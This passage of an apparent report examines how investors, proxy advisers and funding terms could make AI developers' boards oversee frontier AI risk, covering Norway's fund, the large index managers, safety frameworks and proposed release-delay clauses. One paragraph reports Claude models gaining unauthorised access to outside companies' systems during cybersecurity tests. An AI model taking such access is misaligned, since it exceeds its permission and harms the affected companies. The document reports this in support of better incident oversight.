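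Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics could recommend that the fund exclude a company, for example for serious human rights violations, and the central bank's board would decide. The government then suspended new exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. The war in Gaza had made the fund's investments controversial, and ministers worried that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies that worked for Israel. The central bank can still lift old exclusions.

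The committee reported in October 2026 and recommended giving the central bank more responsibility for following up with companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Amnesty International warned in *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* that the proposed changes could seriously weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and make the fund less transparent.

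The fund can also sell for financial reasons, when it thinks a company's poor management of social or environmental risks will eventually cost shareholders money. It made 58 such decisions in 2025 and has made 633 since 2012. It estimates they have raised the return on its shares by about 0.01 percentage points a year. The published reasons include corruption, coal and water use, but not AI.

Neither route is much of a threat to the biggest AI companies. The finance ministry limits how far the fund's holdings can differ from a market index, and leaving out Microsoft or Nvidia would use up far more of that limit than leaving out a small steel producer. The threat of selling probably has more influence on a medium-sized company that uses AI badly than on the companies that build the most capable models.

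### Other European investors

Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) compares what several investors ask of companies. It finds that European and British investors were well ahead of the largest American managers, who had published no framework for AI risk. It attributes the gap partly to the European Union's AI Act and partly to a broader view in Europe of what investors owe their clients.

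Legal & General, a large British fund manager, asks companies to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk, and to brief the board on the company's own AI risks at least once a year. It also wants companies with high-risk systems to consider outside assessments. Naming a person or committee is useful because an investor who is unhappy with a company's AI oversight then knows whom to vote against.

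Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, says it will consider such a vote if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and the company's governance of AI is inadequate, for example because the board lacks expertise or internal controls are weak. Two American public pension funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, have similar policies but act only when poor oversight has hurt shareholders. Railpen's test covers harm to people who own no shares, but it still requires the harm to have happened, so a developer that took a reckless risk without causing harm would pass.

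Some investors act together. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the World Benchmarking Alliance convenes, has pressed the largest technology companies since 2022. The fund managers Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam lead it. From 2024 it asked companies to publish four things:

- the ethical principles that guide their AI
- how they govern and oversee AI, from development to use
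- the tools and programmes that put the principles into practice
- how they assess AI's effects, especially on human rights

Majority Action reports these requests but not how many companies met them. The title of the coalition's December 2025 progress report, *Plugging the AI transparency gap*, suggests that many still had not. Even if every company complied, investors would get only published documents. A company could meet all four requests and still launch a model against its testers' advice, although the second and fourth would at least show whether it had a process for hearing that advice.

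### What stewardship codes require

Stewardship codes in several countries also set standards for how investors look after other people's money. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors and company reporting in Britain, publishes the British code, and the current version took effect on 1 January 2026. Investors sign up voluntarily, and the council can refuse those whose reports fall short.

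Signatories must explain their policies and report each year on their actions and the results, including how they engaged with companies, voted, and responded to risks that affect whole markets. The code does not prescribe particular choices, so an investor could comply without ever mentioning AI.

The 2026 code also defines stewardship more narrowly than the previous one. It describes the goal as creating long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries. The previous definition mentioned benefits for the economy, the environment and society as well. A universal owner can still raise the danger of an AI-assisted epidemic under the new wording, but it has to argue from its clients' interests, much as the Norwegian fund does.

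### Whether engagement works

The best-known evidence comes from *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015), which uses the private records of one large investor that engaged with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The records covered 2,152 attempts to change company practices, from board independence to climate change policy. The investor achieved its aim in 18% of them, after about a year and a half on average.

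The companies' shares earned abnormal returns averaging 2.3% in the year after the investor first made contact. The average was 7.1% for successful attempts, while failed attempts had no significant effect, so trying did not seem to hurt shareholders. Investors succeeded more often on environmental and social subjects when they worked together. The Norwegian fund joins some investor initiatives but does not coordinate its votes with anyone, so it gives up some of that advantage.

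McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2016) surveyed institutional investors for *Behind the Scenes*. Of the 143 that responded, 63% had held direct discussions with a company's management in the previous five years, and 45% had spoken to directors without management present. They usually tried talking before they sold, and long-term investors intervened more than short-term ones. Investors therefore often apply pressure privately, and public votes show only a small part of it.

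Neither study proves that engagement causes improvement. Dimson and colleagues relied on one investor's records of its own successes, and that investor may have chosen companies that were about to improve anyway. Managers might also agree to a request mainly because business is going well, which would raise the share price even without the engagement. The survey relied on investors' own accounts, and those who engage a lot were probably more willing to answer.

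The Norwegian fund has tried to measure the effect of its engagement by comparing 59 companies that it had urged to adopt a net zero emissions target with similar companies that it had not approached on the subject. Of the companies it engaged, 17% set a science-based target, as did 2% to 16% of those in the comparison groups. The difference between 17% and 16% amounts to less than one of the 59 companies. The fund concluded, fairly cautiously, that its engagement "can play a role".

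The requests in these studies were also modest. Publishing a target or adding an independent director is a small burden for a company compared with delaying its main product while competitors launch theirs. An investor that succeeds with fewer than one in five of the easier requests should expect to do worse with the harder ones. An AI developer may also release several models in the year and a half before an investor gets an answer.

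Still, engagement suits some parts of AI risk oversight quite well. An investor can ask for a named committee, a reporting line from testers to directors, or an outside audit, none of which requires stopping a particular launch. Companies sometimes agree to requests of this size. In 2024 the AFL-CIO withdrew proposals for reports on AI at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both, according to Makinde and Lee in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

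### Are published principles worth much?

Critics argue that policies are easy to publish and change little. The criticism applies to companies as well as investors. Makinde and Lee cite research by Öykü Işık and Ankita Goswami, who found that companies struggle to turn their AI principles into lasting practice because nobody is clearly accountable and resources are short. Companies will mainly produce principles if that is mainly what investors ask for.

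The Norwegian fund faces the same criticism over climate change, where its policy is older and more detailed. ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record* reported that the campaign group Future in Our Hands examined 23 important votes at 12 oil and gas producers in 2025 and found that the fund had opposed directors in only three cases. The fund supported 73 sustainability proposals overall in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE. Fewer proposals reached a vote, but the share it supported also fell, from about 34% to 23%.

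The fund replies that many of those proposals were poorly aimed, too prescriptive, or asked for things that companies already did. It owns a small part of each company and doesn't want to manage any of them. Smith Ihenacho argues that companies listen because the fund is patient and predictable, and that it has to be honest about "where our role as a responsible investor ends". Publishing expectations is part of this approach, since directors can see in advance what might lose them the fund's vote.

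That is a reasonable defence when the fund sometimes follows through with a vote. Its expectations had consequences at the 35 companies where it opposed directors over environmental or social failures, but its expectations on AI have had few so far. None of its votes at the big technology companies described here went against a director because of AI, and it found nothing significantly wrong with how the boards of Amazon and Alphabet oversaw AI. Those boards may have met its standards, and its private meetings may have helped, but the fund has published no assessment that would let anyone check.

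The fund could study its engagement on AI with fairly little work. For its study of climate engagement, it used AI to search the notes of 32,000 company meetings and found that the share covering climate had risen from 7% in 2015 to almost 30% in 2024. Searching the notes for discussions of AI would show how often the fund had raised the subject with boards. The fund could then compare what those companies did with what similar companies did without being asked.

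## BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and the proxy advisers: who sets governance priorities

The American fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast roughly a quarter of the votes at large US companies, but their priorities for 2026 hardly mention AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the average listed company, has told boards what it expects of them on AI. Many smaller investors have relied on proxy advisers instead of writing their own policies. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest advisers, has a policy on AI but plans to stop offering standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season.

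### How three managers came to hold so many votes

Index funds don't need analysts to choose shares, so they can charge very low fees, and savers have moved trillions of dollars into them since the 1990s. A large index fund costs little more to run than a small one, so the biggest managers could cut their fees the most, which brought them still more money. Savers own the funds, but the manager normally decides how to vote the funds' shares.

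In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three managers' average combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. This gave them about 25% of the votes cast, because many other shareholders do not vote. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that this share of the votes could reach about 40% within two decades.

Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* puts its funds' holdings of US shares at $7.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of the American stock market. BlackRock's clients held about $8.9 trillion of listed shares worldwide in June 2026, over 90% of it in index strategies, according to BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight*. State Street manages more than $5.6 trillion of assets of all kinds, according to *State Street Publishes Updated Global Proxy Voting and Engagement Policy* (2026). If the three cast 25% of the votes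 on a shareholder proposal and all oppose it, the proposal needs two-thirds of the remaining votes to pass.

The managers have started to give some of this power away. BlackRock lets some clients choose a different voting policy, and by June 2026 clients with $923 billion of its $8.8 trillion in index shares had done so. State Street has a similar programme. Vanguard split its voting team in two at the start of 2026, partly to answer criticism that it controlled too many votes, according to Chang, an analyst at Georgeson, which advises companies on shareholder votes. Westcott reports in *Vanguard Releases 2026 U.S. Voting Policies* that, for now, the two teams follow identical policies for US companies.

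### What the 2026 priorities say about AI

BlackRock's *Engagement Priorities Summary for Benchmark Policies* (2026) sets out the five subjects it most often raises with companies. One of them includes climate, but AI does not appear. BlackRock's *Our approach to engagement on corporate strategy, purpose, and financial resilience* mentions AI once, as one of several "mega forces" changing the business environment. BlackRock wants companies to explain how they adapt to such forces, which concerns strategy more than safety.

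Vanguard reported that in 2025 American boards were recruiting directors to fill gaps in AI skills, and were watching AI both as a risk and as a way to raise returns. State Street Investment Management reported meeting Microsoft in the third quarter of 2025 to discuss AI and data centres. It asked how Microsoft's board oversaw them, but most of its account concerned carbon-free energy, the power grid and the cost of cutting emissions.

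| Manager | Published priorities | How AI appears | Support for environmental and social proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Board quality; strategy and financial resilience; executive pay; climate and nature; effects on people | A force changing business conditions | 1 of 318 worldwide, year to June 2026 |
| Vanguard | Board composition; oversight of strategy and risk; executive pay; shareholder rights | A risk and opportunity that boards are watching | 0 of 241 in the US, 2025 |
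| State Street | Board oversight; disclosure; shareholder protection | The subject of a meeting with Microsoft | 7% in the US, 2025 season |

Majority Action found in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies. This still appears to be true of the three biggest managers. BlackRock and Vanguard had already updated their policies in January, and Georgeson's summary of State Street's April changes includes nothing on AI. BlackRock and Vanguard usually revise their policies at the start of the year, so the next likely time for a change is January 2027.

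State Street's new policy does affect AI indirectly. State Street will not support a shareholder proposal on a subject that the company has not found material to its business (Morrison, 2026, *State Street Investment Management Provides US-Specific Guidelines for 2026*). In effect, the company decides which subjects its shareholders can raise with State Street's support. The largest technology companies already list AI among the risks in their annual reports, so proposals about it could still qualify. But a proposal about the risk of AI helping someone build a weapon might not qualify if the company has described only copyright lawsuits as a material risk of AI.

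Vanguard's policy has become less specific about when Vanguard might vote against directors. Chang reports that the policy used to list reasons for doing so. One was a board's failure to identify and monitor material risks, including social and environmental ones. The 2026 version drops the list, so directors no longer have written notice that such a failure could lose them Vanguard's vote. Westcott sees no substantive revisions, while Chang thinks Vanguard's teams have gained flexibility. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Capital Management* (2026), the teams decide every vote case by case, so Vanguard can still vote against a director for poor oversight of AI.

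### How a priority reaches a board

An investor who cares about a risk usually starts by writing it into a policy. It then asks the company which directors are responsible for that risk and what they do about it. If the answers are poor, it votes against one or more of those directors, often the chair of the relevant committee, and checks a year later whether anything has changed. The director almost always keeps the seat, but a fall in support from 97% to 75% embarrasses the whole board, and other investors take it as a sign that something is wrong.

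Toronto-Dominion Bank agreed in 2024 to pay a record $3 billion in penalties over money laundering. Before the 2025 annual meeting, State Street spoke to the bank's lead independent director about how the board had overseen the problem. State Street then withheld its votes from three directors who had served on the risk and audit committees before the investigations began. The bank later published more about its progress in fixing its controls, though regulators were also pressing it to do so.

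In 2025, without waiting for a scandal, BlackRock declined to support a routine vote of approval for the board of Eregli, a Turkish steel company, because it could not see how the company dealt with climate risk. Eregli then published more about how its board oversaw that risk, and in 2026 BlackRock voted in favour. BlackRock could treat an AI developer the same way, but AI, unlike climate, is not one of its published priorities.

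Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its US voting guidelines for 2025. It expects companies that use or develop AI to have strong internal rules and to explain the board's role. It generally does not recommend votes against directors for weak oversight or poor disclosure alone. It identifies the directors responsible and considers recommending votes against them only after a serious incident, when there is evidence that poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders.

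The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System has adopted almost the same policy. The Vermont Pension Investment Commission asks companies to describe how directors keep up with AI and ensure the company develops it responsibly. It too reviews the responsible directors only after poor oversight has materially affected shareholders. Both funds are small, but Majority Action says they are the first US public pension funds to hold boards accountable for AI in their voting policies. Larger funds have mostly asked companies questions about AI. In 2025 CalSTRS, which manages California teachers' pensions, spoke to executives at 18 companies about AI's effects on their workers.

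There is a reasonable case for a proxy adviser to wait for a serious incident before it punishes a board. An adviser that covers thousands of companies can't judge whether each one's safety tests are good enough, but a serious incident is evidence that anyone can check. If the adviser acted sooner, it might punish a board that oversees safety well but describes its oversight badly.

But under this policy, directors who refused to hear the testers in the earlier example would lose no votes if the launch happened to go well. If the model helped someone cause an epidemic, the policy would apply only if the company's own shareholders suffered, and by then a vote against a committee chair would do very little to remedy the harm.

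### What boards have disclosed

Boards have told investors more about AI even though few investors have threatened to vote against them. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* examined the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, the largest American companies, and found that 54% described some board oversight of AI. Of those, 63% assigned it to a committee and the rest to the full board. About 45% of the companies described an AI policy, but only 28% described both a policy and board oversight, so about 29% disclosed neither.

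Smaller companies disclose much less. ISS, the other large proxy adviser, examined more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245, or about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI, according to *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026). But in a 2024 Glass Lewis survey, 65% of American investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a committee's charter or a similar document.

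According to Henderson and Smith, companies also credited 5% of S&P 500 directors with AI experience in 2026, up from 1% in 2022.

These figures are weak evidence of AI risk oversight. Companies write their own descriptions of directors, and a company that wants to look prepared can describe an old software job as AI experience, so some of the increase may come from new wording. Someone who has sold AI products also counts as experienced, but may know little about testing a model for dangerous abilities.

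Disclosure also describes how oversight is structured without showing whether it works. A committee can have AI in its charter and discuss it for only ten minutes a year. Boeing's board already had a safety committee when a panel came off one of the company's aircraft. Investors would learn more from how often AI testers spoke to the committee, what the directors asked, and whether the directors had ever delayed a product. Companies rarely publish this information, partly because it could help competitors or people suing them.

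In Wenger's comparison of three companies, the weapons maker Lockheed Martin divided oversight of AI among its full board and three committees and identified the directors with relevant expertise. Meta named a committee but disclosed neither its directors' skills nor any training for them. Lockheed faced no AI proposals from shareholders in 2025, while Meta faced several. Wenger suggests that Lockheed's openness may have satisfied investors. Lockheed may also have attracted less attention than Meta, whose products billions of people use. Neither explanation shows which company's AI is safer.

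### Do index funds change how companies are governed?

Even if index fund managers made AI a priority, their size might not be enough to change boards. Researchers have tried to measure their influence by comparing companies on either side of the boundary between two stock indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the thousand largest American companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next two thousand. A company just below the boundary is among the biggest in the Russell 2000, so it gets a much larger weight in its index than a slightly bigger company at the bottom of the Russell 1000 gets in its own. Index funds therefore tend to own more of the smaller company, although the two are otherwise similar.

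Appel, Gormley and Keim (2016) used this difference in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners*, with data from 1998 to 2006. They found that companies with more index fund ownership had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. They concluded that the funds influenced companies through their large blocks of votes. Higher index fund ownership was also associated with better long-term performance.

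Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Index Funds Monitor?*. They compared companies that moved between the two indexes with similar companies that did not move. Growth in index fund ownership led to less independent boards and to executive pay that was less closely tied to performance. Index funds were also less likely than actively managed funds to vote against management on contentious questions, and the researchers found no evidence that the funds engaged effectively with companies, publicly or privately.

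The two papers disagree about independent directors. This may be because companies on either side of the boundary differ in ways other than who owns them, which would distort the earlier comparison. The later method reduces that problem by following companies as they move across the boundary. Index fund managers may also have changed as they grew and came under more political scrutiny.

Even if Appel and colleagues are right, these managers would find AI oversight harder to assess than board independence. A manager can apply a simple rule about the number of independent directors to thousands of companies. BlackRock still does this, and in the year to June 2026 it declined to support directors at 1,819 companies over concerns about independence. It could apply an equally simple rule about whether a developer has named a committee for AI, but judging whether that committee asks good questions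 would take much more work.

### The universal owner argument

An index fund that covers the whole market owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and in the banks, hospitals and factories that an AI accident might damage. Its manager is therefore the clearest example of a universal owner. Some people argue that such owners should want AI companies to compete less recklessly. When one developer launches early to take customers from another, a fund that owns shares in both gains much less than the winner, but it bears part of the damage if the launch goes wrong.

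The table uses invented figures. A developer can add $20 billion to its own value by skipping some safety tests and launching early, and $15 billion of that comes from listed competitors. The early launch also creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs other companies $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion.

| Effect of launching early | Shareholder who owns only the developer | Shareholder who owns the whole market |
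|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Competitors' loss | None | −$15 billion |
| Expected cost of an accident to other companies | None | −$10 billion |
| Value of all holdings | +$20 billion | −$5 billion |

The first shareholder would prefer to launch early, while the second would prefer to run the tests. But the second shareholder's preference depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $1 billion and the second shareholder gains $4 billion from launching early. The table also leaves out the benefits to other companies. If the new model makes banks and hospitals more productive, a universal owner has a reason to want it sooner. The calculation also counts deaths or lost freedoms only as far as they reduce companies' profits.

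Even where the argument favours caution, the manager gains little by acting on it. Suppose its funds hold 5% of a company worth $3 trillion, and better oversight would make the company worth 0.1% more. The funds' investors gain $150 million. If the manager charges a 0.05% fee, it earns an extra $75,000 a year, which might not pay for one analyst. Its competitors' funds own the same company and gain just as much without spending anything.

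Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each spent less than 0.2% of their fee income on stewardship. They also argued that the managers have reasons to defer to companies, such as winning business from those companies' pension plans and avoiding political attacks. BlackRock says it now has more than 60 stewardship staff, one of the largest teams in the industry. In the year to June 2026 it voted on about 154,000 proposals at more than 12,000 companies, or roughly 200 companies per staff member.

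The managers' own policies are another obstacle. BlackRock says it votes solely for its clients' long-term financial interests, which could in principle include avoiding the damage one company does to the others they own. In practice it asks whether a proposal addresses a risk to the performance of the company in question. State Street also looks first at what is material to that company. These tests largely leave out harm to other companies, which is what the universal owner argument is about. The managers also run funds that hold only technology shares, and investors in those funds own none of the hospitals or banks.

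Competition law makes joint action riskier still. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared ownership of competing airlines had raised US ticket prices by 3% to 7%, though other researchers dispute this. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal producers to reduce output. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. If the same managers asked several AI developers to slow down together, they could expect a similar lawsuit. Asking each company separately how its directors hear about failed tests would be much safer, because it does not involve influencing how much anyone produces.

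Politics pushes the managers in the same direction. Republican officials have accused them of using other people's savings to pursue climate and social goals, and the managers have responded by stressing their deference to boards. BlackRock, for instance, chose more neutral wording in its 2026 guidelines to avoid seeming to influence companies' decisions, according to *BlackRock Investment Stewardship's Updated Guidelines*, by Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues. The universal owner argument probably describes the interests of index fund savers fairly well, but it does not predict what the funds' managers will do.

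### The 2025 guidance on meetings with companies

Activists who acquire more than 5% of a listed US company file Schedule 13D, a long form in which they must describe their plans and recent trades. They must also update it quickly when anything important changes. Investors who hold their shares without the purpose or effect of influencing control can file a much shorter form, Schedule 13G. Index fund managers own more than 5% of many companies and trade constantly as money enters and leaves their funds, so filing Schedule 13D for all of those companies would be very burdensome.

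In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued guidance on when an investor's meetings with a company could disqualify it from using the short form. An investor may still tell directors its views and explain how they affect its votes. It risks disqualification if it presses management to make a particular change, for example by implying that it will vote against directors unless the company makes it. The staff's examples included changes to executive pay, takeover defences, and environmental or social policy.

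Georgeson says all three managers significantly cut back their engagement as a result. State Street has the most explicit rules. In meetings with US companies, it now lets the company set the agenda, and it won't say how it plans to vote or explain its past votes. If the conversation turns to a contested board election, emissions targets or changes in how the company allocates its capital, State Street will only listen. At an AI developer, changes in capital allocation could include spending on data centres. BlackRock says it "does not view engagements as a mechanism to affect change".

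In the earlier example, a State Street analyst could ask how the board oversees AI if the company had put the subject on the agenda. The analyst could also say that good boards hear directly from the people who test products. But if the analyst added that State Street would oppose the committee's chair unless the board heard from the testers, State Street might have to file the long form. The Norwegian fund usually owns less than 5% of an American company, so it can speak more freely despite having fewer votes.

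The guidance restricts what managers say more than how they vote. A manager could still publish a policy on AI oversight and vote against directors who fell short of it, without threatening to do so when it meets with the company. This makes clear written policies more useful to boards, but Vanguard has made its policy less specific. BlackRock does not disclose its votes until after each shareholder meeting, so directors may learn of a concern only when the votes are counted.

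### Proxy advisers lose their standard policies

Pension funds and smaller managers may hold shares in thousands of companies and have no one to read the ballots, so many rely on proxy advisers. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 says ISS and Glass Lewis control more than 90% of the proxy adviser market.

*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) found that a negative recommendation from ISS reduced support in the advisory vote on pay by 25 percentage points. Investors might vote against a bad pay plan whether or not ISS objected, so the study used a cutoff in ISS's reviews to isolate the effect of its advice. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its share returns over one and three years were below the median for its industry. Companies just below the cutoff were very similar to those just above it, and chance helped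 determine which side they fell on, but ISS was more likely to recommend against those below.

A similar effect would cut a committee chair's usual 97% support to 72%, which would alarm the board but not remove the director. But a director election is different from an advisory vote on pay, and big managers now rely more on their own teams. BlackRock says it follows no proxy adviser's recommendations. The advisers probably have the most influence over investors too small to do their own research.

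The December 2025 order accused the two firms of promoting political goals and noted that both have foreign owners. It told the SEC to consider revising or withdrawing its rules on proxy advisers, especially those that involve diversity or environmental and social policies, and to consider making the firms register as investment advisers. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible unfair competition and the Labor Department to review the duties of firms that advise pension plans on voting. The order does not mention AI risk, but an adviser under this much scrutiny has good reason to avoid new demands that critics could call political.

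Glass Lewis has decided to end its standard guidelines after the 2026 season and help each client write its own. Its AI policy applied automatically to investors who used those guidelines, but from 2027 each investor will have to decide whether to consider a board's oversight of AI when it votes. Some may choose a stricter rule than the old one, as Railpen did in Britain, but many may never consider the question. Governance Intelligence's *AI oversight tops Glass Lewis 2026 proxy season predictions as pressures mount* (2026) reported that Glass Lewis expected AI governance to be a leading concern for investors in 2026, so the firm is ending its standard policy at a time when it thinks the subject is becoming more important.

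### Voting by in-house AI

JP Morgan and Wells Fargo have said they will replace proxy advisers with their own AI systems. Majority Action says these systems make the voting decisions. Henderson and Smith reported in August that investors were using AI to inform their votes but not yet to decide them. SEC official Brian Daly has suggested that AI agents could eventually both write the voting recommendations and cast the votes.

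Cheap software could remove one of the main obstacles to overseeing boards. A small pension fund could use it to read every company's filings and list the AI developers whose directors never mention safety tests. One investor told Henderson and Smith that "there is no hiding in the footnotes anymore." But software that reads only what companies publish has the same weakness as the disclosure figures, because a well-written description of a committee can hide poor oversight.

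The systems will also reflect their designers' choices. In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (Sadowsky, 2026), a company director imagines software that confuses a board's chair with someone of the same name who was involved in a scandal. The board learns of the mistake only from the vote, and has no analyst to call. Majority Action warns that a system trained mainly on financial measures and past votes may handle risks to the wider economy badly. Few past votes against directors concerned AI, so such a system would probably keep supporting the directors of AI developers unless its owner instructed it to examine how they oversee AI risk.

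## What investors could require of a frontier AI developer's board

Investors have asked AI companies for reports, for named committees and for directors with AI skills, but rarely for anything that would help a board stop a release. What they could reasonably ask for depends on what developers already promise. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

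### What boards have now

The median score on governance among the twelve companies was 20%. Anthropic scored highest, with 49%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 7%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every point would have scored 75%, so most of them could improve a lot by adopting practices that other companies already use.

One criterion was whether a board committee oversees AI risk. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%. OpenAI's safety committee can demand reports, and its board can reverse management's decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues counted Anthropic as the third company with oversight of this kind but gave it only 25%. Under Anthropic's framework, the board approved the policy and received risk reports, but no committee was responsible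 for acting on them. (By October 2026, Anthropic's board did have a committee on safety and risk.) The other nine companies scored 10% or less, so only two of the twelve had a board committee with clear written powers.

Elsewhere, executives usually decide, as they do at Anthropic. At Amazon, a team that finds a dangerous ability in a model reports it to the executive in charge of developing that model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a risk committee made up of managers. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils in its framework and now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a defined way to decide on a release, so most had a procedure, but they left it to people who are also responsible for the product's success.

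Banks and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so Stelling and colleagues think AI developers may simply not have adopted them. The law may also discourage detailed promises. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

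The scores are based on documents, and practice may be better or worse. For example, Google DeepMind scored no more than 10% for board committees, though its parent company, Alphabet, has had a board committee on risk since October 2025.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many statements in its framework from what it "would" do to what it "may" do. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, though it explained its reasons at length. A contract with an investor would be harder to change because the company would need the investor's agreement.

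### Terms for a funding round

Suppose a private developer spends $100 million a month. An investor offers it $1 billion, with $600 million on signing and $400 million when the company launches its next model. Before signing, the investor could ask for five things.

| Term | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A board risk committee that can delay a release | Lets a few directors stop a launch without dismissing anyone | In OpenAI's and Naver's frameworks |
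| Model risk reports go straight to the committee | Directors see the testers' findings as soon as executives do | Partly published: Anthropic's managers pass reports to its board |
| Notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | Directors can act before a failure becomes a scandal | Mostly a proposal, though several frameworks cover how staff respond to incidents |
| Outside review that the company cannot edit | Directors get a second opinion | Partly published: G42 and Anthropic promise outside audits, but no company promises not to interfere |
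| A safety delay breaches no funding condition | The money arrives on time even if the model does not | A proposal |

The committee would need at least one member who understands model testing, and most of its members should not work for the company. The investor could add a protective provision that stops the company from abolishing the committee or weakening its powers without consent. Schuett and colleagues warn that an extra layer of review can make other teams less careful, because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. The committee should therefore review the testers' work rather than replace it.

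Under the second term, the testers in the earlier example would send their findings directly to the committee. Schuett and colleagues describe an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking up. They suggest giving such people a trusted contact who can take the matter to the board's risk committee.

Prompt notice is harder to write into a contract than it looks. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, turned up three incidents. It found a fourth only in August, among transcripts it was gathering for an outside evaluator, though the incident dated from January. A 72-hour deadline that began on discovery would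 have left directors uninformed for about seven months without anyone breaching the contract. The term would also have to require the company to keep records of what its models do and search them regularly. (Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.)

The value of a promise of outside review depends on its details. G42 commits to annual audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic commits to a roughly annual review, but only of whether it followed its procedures, so the reviewer need not assess whether the safeguards work. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without suppression.

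The fifth term has no published example, but it may be the most valuable. Suppose the developer has $120 million left when the testers ask for six more weeks. Waiting would cost $150 million, and the investor's $400 million would arrive only after a launch, so the company would run out of money before the tests were finished. The directors might think the delay was right but be unable to afford it. Under the fifth term, the investor would pay on the original date if the committee ordered the delay.

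The investor would be making a concession by paying before it saw a product. It would probably want a limit of perhaps six months on the delay and a written explanation from the committee, since a company with a late product might otherwise claim the delay was for safety.

Enforcement is another difficulty. An investor who sued because a report never reached the committee would struggle to show a financial loss. The contract could instead let the investor appoint an extra independent director if the company broke the terms. Venture contracts already let investors gain board seats when a company misses a promised payment, so lawyers know how to write such a clause.

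A developer that many investors want to back could refuse all these terms and raise money from others. But the first four would be a fairly small burden on a careful company, and an investor leading the round would have a reasonable chance of getting them. A small investor that asked alone would probably lose its place in the round.

### When the company is listed

Most shareholders of a listed company buy their shares from other shareholders and never negotiate with the company. At Microsoft or Amazon, where nobody holds a majority of the votes, investors could ask the board to write the first four terms into a committee's charter, and vote against the committee's chair if the board refused. A charter is weaker than a contract because the board can usually change it without a shareholder vote.

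Listed companies rarely receive money in instalments that depend on a launch, but executives' bonuses can create similar pressure. Investors vote on executive pay and could ask the company to make sure no bonus shrinks because the committee delayed a model.

US disclosure rules also limit what a listed company can tell investors in private. It generally cannot share important information with only some investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and those investors could not then trade on it. Detailed risk reports would therefore have to stay with the directors, while shareholders got a public summary.

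At a company with a controller, such as Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic, the controller can adopt or ignore these terms regardless of what other shareholders want. Investors have more influence before the company lists, or when it later needs a large private investment. The investors who bought Anthropic shares privately at the time of its public offering were in a much better position to ask for terms than someone buying a few shares in the offering. It is not public whether they asked for any. At OpenAI, where the safety committee can already halt a release, a new funder would strengthen oversight most by agreeing that a halt would not affect its payments to the company.

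### Who gains from speed

Investors would ask for these terms only if they expected to benefit. They share the profit from an early launch, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A universal owner would bear some of that harm through its other holdings.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a formula for what a risky investment is worth to a particular investor:

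RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation.

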